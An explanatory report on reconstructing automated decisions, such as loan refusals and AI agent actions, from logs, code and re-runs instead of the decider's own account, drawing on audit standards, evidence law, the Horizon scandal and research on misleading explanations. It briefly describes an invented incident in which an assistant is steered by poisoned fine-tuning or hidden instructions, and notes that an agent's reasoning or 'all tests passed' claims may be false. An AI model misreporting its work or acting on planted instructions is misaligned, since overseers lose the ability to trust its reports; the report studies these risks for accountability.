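# Reconstructing an automated decision without relying on the decider's own account

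## What it means to reconstruct a decision from outside

Automated systems score loan applications, steer cars, pick benefit claims for investigation and, as AI agents, run commands on people's computers. When one of these decisions does harm, the quickest way to learn why is to ask the organisation that runs the system, or the system itself if it can answer. Reconstruction is slower, because an investigator works out what happened and what caused it from records, code, re-runs and patterns across many decisions, and treats their answer as another claim to check. The *decider* is the automated system together with the organisation behind it, when both give the same account. The *operator* is the organisation alone, which usually also holds the records.

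Suppose a woman applies for an unsecured personal loan. The lender's scoring model uses her income, debts, employment, credit history and postcode to give her 571 points, below the 600 needed for approval. The notice she receives reads "income too low". Yet doubling her income, with everything else unchanged, would raise her score only to 588, still a refusal. With her actual income and the postcode across the river, she would score 624. Her postcode caused the refusal in the sense that, but for it, she would have got the loan. She can't see any of this from what she has, which is the notice, a copy of her application and perhaps a neighbour with the same complaint.

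People who argue about such a case tend to run three questions together:

- What did the system do? It returned 571, and the lender's software turned that into a refusal.
- Which inputs and components produced the output? The postcode did, by way of the scoring model, and not an error in her credit file or a clerk's override.
- Was the decision justified?

Reconstructing a decision means establishing what happened and what produced it. These are separate questions because different processes can produce the same output. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a proposal for recording the decisions of AI agents, starts from two purchasing runs that both return "APPROVE" by different mechanisms. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) likewise ask whether an AI system caused an incident before they ask why.

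Whether the decision was justified depends on law and on what lenders owe applicants, so the answer can change even when the reconstructed facts do not. In a final rule of 22 April 2026, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a neutral-looking criterion such as a postcode could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. The new official comment, quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, covers neutral criteria only where they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July. It did not change the Fair Housing Act, according to Mondaq's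 *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, so a borrower can still bring an effects claim over a loan secured on a home. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued to overturn the rule on 29 October.

So the finding that a postcode lowered an applicant's score by 53 points might support a federal claim over a mortgage but not one over the personal loan in the example. The new wording also makes the lender's intention matter, and a log of scores doesn't record that. An investigator would have to look for evidence of it in emails and design memos.

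### Self-reports, records and artifacts

A *self-report* is anything the decider says about why it decided. The refusal letter is a *reason notice*, a kind of self-report most people have seen. In the United States, a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

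The letter in the example therefore breaks the rule, but she could not tell that from reading it. An honest lender could send the same letter by mistake. The main checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* offers 23 ready-made reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Length of residence". None is about where the applicant lives, so a postcode would have to go on the line marked "Other". The appendix warns lenders that ticking the closest listed factor is not enough, but a carelessly written notice program would do that. Even a careful lender has some latitude. The CFPB lets it compare each of the applicant's factor scores with the average among either people who narrowly passed or all applicants, and the two comparisons can rank the factors differently.

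The law requires explanations of automated decisions only in some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no general right to an explanation, while the EU's data protection regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued circulars interpreting the American credit rule to mean that lenders could not claim a model was too complex to explain. It withdrew those circulars on 12 May 2025, but lenders' duty to give specific reasons remained in force.

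An explanation generated by software is also a self-report, even when it is full of numbers. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes a method for gradient-boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The method produces a table of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, with the contribution of each change to the score. In a test on 2,060 queries, a verifier that had only the table recovered the full gap between the two outcomes, to within 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A compliance reviewer can therefore check the sums without seeing the model, but cannot tell from them whether the lender made the table from the model that scored this particular application.

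Language models add two more forms of account. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) call such traces a kind of evidence with no counterpart in older software. An *answer to a later question* is text that a model writes when someone asks about its earlier behavior, as when a developer asks a coding agent why it deleted a database. The model generates this answer from the question and whatever remains of the earlier session in its input.

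All four are *testimony*: their value depends on the knowledge and honesty of whoever makes them, and auditors and courts rank them accordingly.

A *record* is data captured when the decision was made, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, timestamps and version numbers. An *artifact* is a part of the system or something it leaves behind, such as code, model weights, configuration files or memory contents. For the loan, the useful records are the application data as they reached the model, the score, the time and the model's version number. The artifacts include the model file, the code that prepares the data, and the program that turns a score into a letter. That last program matters because it may be the only place where the wrong reason entered.

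Writing a self-report into a log does not turn it into something better. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that sends email, controls a browser and runs commands for its user. Its session transcripts hold tool calls and reasoning text side by side. The entry for a tool call is evidence that the software issued the call. The entry for a piece of reasoning is evidence that the model produced those words, and whether the words are true remains open. Some proposed measures blur this. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) defines the "reconstructability" of a decision *d* as

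DR(*d*) = 1[action ∈ log] · 1[alternatives ∈ log] · 1[rationale ∈ log],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the item is in the log and 0 if it is not. A robot that logged a false rationale every time would score 100 per cent.

### Models, versions, sampling and hashes

For an investigator's purposes, a *model* is a function that takes in numbers or text and returns numbers or text. It can be written *y* = *f*ᵥ(*x*), where *x* is the input, *y* is the output and *v* is the *model version*, a particular set of weights (the numbers set by training). The loan model returned 571 for her file under one version. After an update, the same file might score 610, and a re-run on the new version would make the refusal look like a clerical error. Retraining will not reliably recover a lost version. Schneider and Breitinger note that random starting values, the random order of the training data and hardware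 that behaves differently from run to run make an exact copy hard to obtain.

A conventional scoring model normally returns the same score for the same file, but a language model's output usually involves chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a procedure known as *sampling*. Suppose a lender used a language model that, for a given file, produced "refuse" with probability 0.7 and "approve" with probability 0.3. Two runs on that file would agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a single re-run that produced "approve" would not prove that anyone had falsified the record. A chain of thought makes runs differ more, because each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next. An agent's actions can also differ between runs, and Gruber and Hilgert warn that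 identical inputs need not leave identical traces on the disk.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, it is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives an entirely different one, and constructing a second file to match a given hash is impractical. The lender can therefore make a *commitment* by publishing the hash of its model file on the day the model goes into service, which reveals nothing useful about the model. If a court's expert later receives the file, the expert can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. For something short and guessable, such as one applicant's postcode, the lender must first mix in a secret random number. Otherwise, anybody could hash every postcode in the country and look for the match.

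Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, suggest hashing as a more reliable way to authenticate a model than watermarks, which people can tamper with or forge. A matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged, not that it scored this application. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call the missing proof "model version attestation", which is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the version, configuration and surrounding data that produced it. They list it as an unsolved problem.

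### Degrees of outside

Few investigators are wholly outside or wholly inside a system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify them by what they can access, and illustrate the scheme with an invented incident that three parties investigate. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has standing instructions, a store of documents to search, and a tool for carrying out transactions. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the data used for fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model), corrupted a stored document, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant reads. A model update or a weak check on the transaction tool could also be the cause.

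| Access | What the investigator holds | Investigator | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data, training configuration | Model provider | The steering traces back to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
| Grey-box | Logs, instructions, document store, tool-call traces; no weights | Advisory firm | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
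| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, timing | Regulator | The harmful behaviour is systematic; its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The regulator also learns, too late, that the provider has already updated the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun stipulate these confidence grades for a fictional incident, and they say nobody has yet tried their workflow on a body of real investigations. The ordering is still believable, but no one in this incident has both good access and independence. The high-confidence finding belongs to the provider, which perhaps has the most to lose from it. If the provider gives the regulator its conclusion without the weights and data behind it, the regulator has only the provider's testimony.

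The labels also vary between authors. For Schneider and Breitinger, white-box access means having the source code, and grey-box access means having a compiled model whose use of memory the investigator can watch. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically excludes the training data, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun include. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data and the results of internal evaluations. That category could be decisive in the loan case, since a design memo might record why the lender put postcodes into the model. This report uses Dehghantanha and Homayoun's division from here on.

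A lender that trained its own model has white-box access to it, and a lender that rents one from a vendor has grey-box access. The applicant has less than black-box access. She has one output and part of one input (she may never have seen the credit file the lender bought), and she cannot submit a second application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes.

### Investigation after the event

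Researchers call this work *AI forensics*. Baggili and Behzadan proposed the field in 2019 and defined it as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Many papers also use the name for the opposite activity, in which police or analysts use AI to sift ordinary evidence. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object that the word "failures" leaves out systems that worked as intended and still matter to a case. The loan model may well be one of these, because it may have weighed the postcode exactly as its designers meant it to.

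Reconstructing a decision differs from testing a system before release, when a tester chooses the inputs, knows which version is running and measures how often something goes wrong. Suppose the lender's tests had found that postcode changed the outcome in 2 per cent of applications. The applicant could not learn from that figure whether hers was among them, and reconstructing her refusal would not reveal the overall rate. Reconstruction also differs from auditing in the broad sense, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, throughout development and deployment, together with ongoing evaluation of their systems and practices against standards. A company could do well in such an audit without knowing why it turned down a particular person.

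An investigator who arrives after the decision also has only the evidence that survives. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* credits black-box audits with results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But an audit tests the system as it runs today, which may differ from the one that made the decision. Some of the evidence closest to a decision, such as the contents of a processor's memory, may be gone before the next request finishes, so investigators collect the most volatile evidence first. Much of the rest exists only if the operator chose, or had a duty, to keep it before anyone asked about the decision. Regulators have begun to address this. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, find that authorities in several jurisdictions are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete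 enough to reconstruct an autonomous system's chain of decisions.

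## How auditors and courts weigh a statement against a record

Auditors have long dealt with organisations that hold the records and have an interest in what those records show. Auditing standards cover company accounts and public spending, but their advice on when to believe a manager, a file or an outsider applies equally to a loan model.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes the rules for auditors of American public programmes. Its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book, divides evidence into three forms. Physical evidence is what auditors see when they inspect people, property or events. Documentary evidence is information that already existed, such as letters, invoices and database extracts. Testimonial evidence is what people tell auditors, for instance in interviews or questionnaires. GAO says the current edition applies to performance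 audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

GAO lists comparisons that usually hold between kinds of evidence, and they do not simply rank documents above testimony. Evidence that auditors examine or compute themselves is more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. Testimony is more reliable when the witness is unbiased, has direct knowledge and can speak freely. Evidence from a knowledgeable and unbiased third party is more reliable than evidence from the managers under audit. GAO warns that these comparisons cannot settle a case by themselves.

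Auditors of listed companies in the United States follow *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Under it, auditors consider whether evidence is relevant, meaning that it bears on the claim being tested, and whether it is reliable. Most other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 or a local edition of it. The British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), ranks documents as generally more reliable than spoken evidence. For example, notes made during a meeting are more reliable than a later spoken account of it. The standard allows for important exceptions, such as an independent source who may be unreliable because they do not know the subject.

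On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the ISAs, released a draft revision of ISA 500 that would make the international rules stricter. Auditors must now "consider" whether information is reliable, but the draft would require them to evaluate its reliability and obtain evidence for their view. The Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), lists five attributes to look at where they matter: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Comments are due by 15 December, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final text.

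### Why asking is not enough

Besides comparing patterns across figures, the standards describe six main ways to test a claim. The loan refusal from the previous section shows how they differ.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | In the loan case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people | Asks the credit manager why the letter gave income as the reason | The manager may not know, or may prefer not to say |
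| Inspection | Examines records, documents or objects | Reads the score log and the letter | A document is only as good as the process that made it |
| Observation | Watches others carry out a process | Watches staff handle a new application | It covers one moment, and people may behave differently when watched |
| Confirmation | Gets a reply directly from a third party | Asks the credit bureau which file it sent | The bureau does not know what the model did with the file |
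| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Adds up the applicant's points | Correct sums can start from wrong numbers |
| Reperformance | Independently carries out a procedure that the company says it carried out | Scores the recorded application again | The auditor needs the right inputs and the right version |

The PCAOB and the FRC both treat inquiry as necessary but insufficient. The PCAOB states that asking company staff does not, by itself, support a conclusion about whether a *control* works. A control is a check or safeguard that a company builds into its routine, such as a monthly comparison of refusal letters with the scores behind them.

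Even an honest statement can be weak evidence, because most people would give the same answer whether or not it was true. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the lender's letter program works properly. If it works, the credit manager will say so. If it doesn't, there is still a 95 per cent chance that the manager will say it works, having never noticed a fault. The manager's assurance should therefore raise the auditor's confidence only from 80 per cent to about 81 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95)).

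Suppose the auditor instead compares 20 randomly chosen letters with the model's actual scoring, and all 20 are right. A program that gets 14 per cent of letters wrong would pass that test only about 5 per cent of the time, so if the auditor has that kind of fault in mind, confidence rises to nearly 99 per cent. But a program that gets 2 per cent wrong would pass two times in three, and the applicant's letter could be one of the wrong ones. Auditors mostly want to know whether a whole set of figures is sound, but someone reconstructing one refusal has to test that refusal as well.

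Auditors have to obtain *written representations*, which IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish edition of ISA 580, defines as written statements that management provides to the auditor. ICAEW's *Obtaining written representations in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018) explains that they support other evidence but are not sufficient evidence of anything they cover. For example, a lender's director might sign a statement that the model file the lender has handed over is the one it was using on the day of the refusal. The signature would make it awkward for the lender to change its story later, but it would not show that the file was the one in use.

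Auditors still spend a lot of time talking to people. Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts* says that testimony produces leads that other sources do not, and GAO notes that it can help auditors interpret documents. Someone has to explain, for example, that a column headed "ovr_2" records a manual override. An answer that conflicts with a record is also useful, because the FRC's standard then requires the auditor to do whatever extra work is needed to resolve the conflict. The FRC also treats management's refusal to give a requested representation as evidence.

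For some questions, there may be little evidence except testimony. The FRC acknowledges that there may be limited information to support what managers say they intend to do, and suggests looking at their reasons, whether they have followed through on past plans, and whether they are able to carry out the current one. That advice concerns plans, but an investigator asking why a lender put postcodes into its model has a similar problem. They would need to interview the people who chose the inputs and compare their answers with memos written at the time.

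### The evidence in the loan case, item by item

GAO would class the *reason notice* as documentary evidence because it is a letter, but its content is still testimony. The letter is excellent evidence that the lender told the applicant, on a certain date, that her income was too low. She has the original, so the lender cannot revise it undetected. But the letter ranks last as evidence of what produced the refusal.

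A *generated explanation*, such as a table showing how many points she lost for each factor, ranks only slightly higher. Its extra detail gives an auditor more chances to catch an error, but correct sums do not show that the table describes the model that scored her. The PCAOB has rules for a comparable case, in which a company relies on a specialist such as a property valuer. The auditor examines the specialist's data, assumptions and methods, and seeks more persuasive evidence the more power the company has over the specialist's judgement. Those rules do not strictly apply to an explanation program, which is not a person or a firm, but the same kinds of questions are useful. The auditor can ask which application the program explained, which average applicant it compared her with, and whether it called the real scoring model or an approximation. If the lender answers all of these from memory,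 the answers add very little evidence.

A *log exported by the operator* is better evidence than a statement because it dates from the decision, and the lender kept it to run its business before anyone complained. The PCAOB tells auditors who use such company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. An export needs particular care because someone wrote the query that selected the rows and columns. If the query left out a column for manual overrides, the file could mislead even if every number in it were correct.

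A *log held by a third party* is normally more reliable than the lender's own, because the lender could not have altered it. If the credit bureau sends its copy of the applicant's file straight to the auditor, the auditor has a confirmation. If the lender passes on a file that it says came from the bureau, the PCAOB requires the auditor to understand where the file came from and how the lender handled it, then to test it for changes or test the controls over it. The bureau's log can show that the lender received an accurate credit history at 14:02, but not how many points the applicant lost because of their postcode. A software vendor that hosts the scoring model might hold a log of the score itself, which would be much more relevant, but the vendor has an interest in defending its product.

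The *auditor's own re-run* ranks highest because auditors put the most trust in evidence they obtain directly. The auditor puts the recorded application through the recorded model version and gets 571, which matches the log. This strongly supports the log, because a careless error in the inputs, version number or score would probably have produced a mismatch. But the re-run still depends partly on the lender. The inputs came from the lender's log and the model from its servers, so a lender that falsified both consistently would pass. The match also doesn't explain the score. To learn whether the postcode made the difference, the auditor has to change the postcode and run the model again.

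The order is a starting point, and a combination of items is usually stronger evidence than the best single item. Under the FRC's standard, consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items taken separately. The benefit depends on the sources really being different. If one program writes both the letter and the table of points, their agreement adds almost no assurance. A match between the bureau's copy of the file and the inputs in the lender's log, however, removes one of the two weak points in the re-run.

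### Whether a log is a record or more testimony

The lender's programmers decided what the log would contain, so some of its entries amount to testimony, but not all. To tell which ones do, it helps to ask what would have to go wrong for an entry to be false.

When the software computes a score of 571, a few lines of code copy the number into the log. That entry can be false only if the code has a bug or somebody changed the number afterwards. An auditor can investigate both possibilities without trusting anyone's account of why the model did what it did. The same log may have a field headed "principal reason" that contains "income". A program had to work out that explanation and may have used a poor method, so the entry could be wrong even if every component ran as its programmers intended.

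The same test applies to an AI agent's files. If the model writes "all tests passed" into a progress file, that line is testimony, even if it has a timestamp. It may well be true, and an auditor can check it by reading the test output that the surrounding software logged.

Auditors judge log entries that qualify as records by the controls around them. They ask who can write to the log, who can edit or delete entries, whether the system logs every decision or only some, and whether anyone routinely compares the log with another source. A tamper-evident log can show whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when the software wrote it.

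### Machine output in court

Courts have long tested human witnesses, mainly through the oath and cross-examination. Under the hearsay rule, a court generally will not accept an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot question the speaker. These methods do not work on software, which cannot take an oath or be cross-examined.

In "Machine Testimony", published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2017, the American legal scholar Andrea Roth argued that courts had been forcing machine output into categories that did not fit, treating it sometimes as hearsay, sometimes as a physical object and sometimes as part of a human expert's method. With some output, a jury has to decide whether to believe the machine, much as it would a witness. Human statements carry "hearsay dangers", such as lying, ambiguity, faulty memory and misperception. Roth described "black box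 dangers" in machine output, which can be false by design, unclear or based on unsound analysis.

A machine's statement can be deliberately false, inarticulate or based on unsound analysis, even though the machine has no mind. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, so the readings were false by design. A refusal notice is inarticulate if it gives the reason as "income" when the real issue is the ratio of debt to income. The risk of unsound analysis arose in a New York murder prosecution in 2016, when two DNA-matching programs examined evidence. One implicated the defendant, and the other was inconclusive. Both used respectable statistical methods, but they disagreed because of assumptions that a jury could not see in either printout.

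Roth proposed rules for how people design and operate machines that produce evidence, access for the opposing party before trial, the chance to challenge a machine with its own inconsistent outputs, and in some cases a requirement of corroboration. These proposals do not depend on treating a program as a person, so they largely withstand the objection that machines have no motive to lie and that courts already know how to test a scientific method. She also argued that a machine can count as a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and that confrontation should mean a real opportunity to impeach the source. This resembles what auditors do when they move from inquiry to reperformance.

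American rule-makers have chosen a narrower approach. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid this requirement by offering a program's output without an expert, or through a technician who ran the program but knows nothing about how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The first version, quoted in Law360, applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" and exempted basic scientific instruments.

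The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, describes the responses as mixed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A few commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

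In May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of sending it forward. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to get reasonable notice. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

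The redraft would probably treat the loan score differently depending on what the lender wanted to prove with it. If the lender offers the log only to show that its system returned 571, no expert opinion is involved. If it offers the score to show that the applicant was likely to default, it is offering a prediction, and Rule 707 would require proof that the model makes such predictions reliably. The definition also seems to leave out ordinary accounting software, the kind that caused the harm in Britain's best-known case.

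### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors. Many had said all along that Horizon was wrong.

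The law in England and Wales made it hard to challenge a computer record. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on such a record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and believed that most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data entry. Courts then presumed under common law that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters had no such evidence because Fujitsu held the fault reports.

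Civil courts also trusted the system's records. Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington and repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself. In January 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

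A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, finally obtained the other records. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and workarounds, and tracked individual incidents in tickets called PEAKs. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log. Once the claimants had both, their expert, Jason Coyne, could follow particular bugs from the first complaint through diagnosis to the effect on branch accounts. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, relied more on a statistical argument that bugs were too rare to explain the claimants' losses. Even so, the two experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 distinct bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

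Witnesses mattered as well. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described how support staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had publicly denied. Some of those changes could appear in the records as the subpostmaster's own work, so the log could be wrong about who made a change, which is what prosecutors used it to prove. Angela Burke, who worked in a branch, tracked down a customer and got his bank's record of a £150 withdrawal, which showed that Horizon had lost the transaction.

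In his judgment on the Horizon Issues on 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence and rejected Worden's calculation. He found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version introduced in 2010 still had a significant number of bugs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that overturned hundreds more.

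The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It suggested that any new rule should not cover simpler material such as text messages and breath-test readings.

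## Why an outsider cannot check an explanation the decider supplies

The Horizon claimants won after they obtained Fujitsu's fault records, but someone who has just been refused a loan usually has only the lender's letter. Even if the letter is detailed, she generally cannot verify it against what she knows about herself, because a lender that wants to hide the basis of a refusal can write an explanation that is correct on every point she can test.

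### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour. He can't admit that, so he blames their white shoes. The person is wearing white shoes and has been refused entry, so the explanation fits everything they can see.

They divide a model's inputs into features the operator is willing to mention and features it wants to hide. The operator may hide a feature for legal or commercial reasons, so the argument applies to a postcode whether or not any law forbids its use. They represent an applicant as *x* = (*p*, *h*), where *p* is the permitted features and *h* is the hidden ones. The real classifier *C* uses both and returns the decision *y* = *C*(*p*, *h*). The operator then builds a substitute *C*′ that ignores *h* but gives the same answer for this applicant, so *C*′(*p*)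 = *y*. It sends her the real decision with an explanation of the substitute.

We can see how easy this is by replacing the lender's scoring model with a small decision tree that splits applicants by postcode. The tree approves anyone north of the river who earns at least 20,000 a year and anyone south of it who earns at least 50,000. The applicant lives on the south bank and earns 24,000, so the lender refuses her. As in the original example, the lender would still refuse her if her income doubled, but would approve her if she moved across the river.

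The lender now copies the tree, deletes the postcode question, and keeps only the branch that the applicant went down. The remaining tree has one rule, "approve at 50,000 or more", so the lender can honestly describe it as "income too low". She can confirm that she earns less than 50,000 and that the lender refused her, but she can't tell from the explanation that her postcode set the threshold.

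| Tree | Applicant on the south bank, earning 24,000 | Applicant on the north bank, earning 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The real one | Refuse | Approve |
| Substitute made for her ("approve at 50,000 or more") | Refuse | Refuse, which is wrong |
| Substitute made for him ("approve at 20,000 or more") | Approve, which is wrong | Approve |

No one can detect the swap from a single explanation, because an honest lender that required 50,000 from everybody would send her exactly the same letter. The lender also has many substitutes to choose from. Exactly half of all classifiers that use only permitted features refuse her, as the lender needs, because each one that refuses her can be paired with one that reverses all its answers and approves her. Most of the classifiers that refuse her would be too absurd for anyone to believe, but pruning the real tree tends to leave a plausible one.

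The lender is more likely to be caught when applicants compare letters. If the man across the river asks why he got his loan, the lender will tell him that 24,000 is enough. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an *incoherent pair* if they match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. Any model that uses a hidden feature must have at least one such pair, because using hidden features means that changing them alone can change a decision.

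Finding a pair is harder than knowing that one exists. The only guaranteed method is to try every possible input, and 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations. The two people must also match on everything else the model uses, including credit-file entries that neither may have seen, and the lender may not publish a list of what the model uses.

Le Merrer and Trédan measured the difficulty on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict who was a bad risk, then swapped sensitive features between customers and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed 0.27 per cent of the time when they swapped sex and marital status, and 4.25 per cent when they also swapped age, employment and foreign status. They calculate that a tester would need 2,555 pairs in the first case and 160 in the second to be 99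 per cent confident of catching the model; an operator could block the tester's account long before that. The average rates alone imply somewhat fewer pairs, about 1,700 and 110.

Those networks learned from ordinary data, and nobody designed them to discriminate. Heavier discrimination is easier to catch. If a lender approves 60 per cent of north-bank applicants but only 48 per cent of otherwise identical south-bank ones, and everyone who would pass on the south bank would also pass on the north, then 12 per cent of matched pairs are incoherent. A tester would need 37 pairs to be 99 per cent confident of finding one. An organisation that can submit test applications could easily submit that many, but a single applicant has only one letter to examine.

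### How many letters a consumer group would need

Suppose a consumer group collects thousands of letters and checks them against the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many it would need. They study *local explanations*, which explain one decision rather than the whole system, and they assume these explanations are more definite than a normal refusal letter. Each consists of a region *R* around the applicant and a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the real model *f* inside that region. An example is "among people with incomes between 20,000 and 30,000 and debts above 5,000, we refuse".

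An explanation is consistent if its rule agrees with the real decisions for nearly everyone in the region. Its error is

*L*(*x*) = Pr[*g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ is in *R*],

the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer. The group picks a tolerance, perhaps 10 per cent, and tries to estimate what fraction of the lender's explanations exceed it. It cannot choose whom to test. It gets a random sample of applicants, with the decision and the explanation for each.

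To test the explanation in one letter, the group needs letters from other people who fall inside the same region. If the region holds one applicant in a thousand, the group must collect about a thousand letters for each useful one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share held by the smallest region the *locality*, λ, and prove that the number of letters needed grows roughly as 1/λ. With many fewer, every auditing method goes wrong at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations. With enough letters, using half the sample to check the explanations given to the other half is a simple method that works.

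The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case in which the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If an explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a straight-line rule, then either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. That limit is one person in 81 with 5 features, one in 59,049 with 11, and one in about 3.5 billion with 21.

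Loan applicants do not lie on nested spheres, so these figures are only an illustration. The lower bound is also a worst-case result. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that one popular method, Anchors, which looks for regions as large as possible, can give auditable explanations for simple tables of data. Their stronger claim, that a collective of users can never guarantee trust in a model, seems to go further than their proofs do for a lender with a dozen inputs. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, and a consistent explanation could still mislead. Real refusal letters don't allow even a consistency test, because a reason such as "income too low" doesn't specify the region where it applies. If the group finds an approved applicant with the same income, the lender can always answer that his case was different.

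### Explanations that are true and beside the point

An operator can also mislead people without stating anything false. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims used records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A commercial tool called COMPAS had scored each defendant's risk of reoffending. Zhou and Joachims built a deliberately racist classifier that sorted defendants by race, then searched for ways to defend its decisions without mentioning race, sex or age. Each defence was that past defendants who shared one or two characteristics with the defendant in question, such as the type of charge, reoffended significantly more (or less) often than defendants in general.

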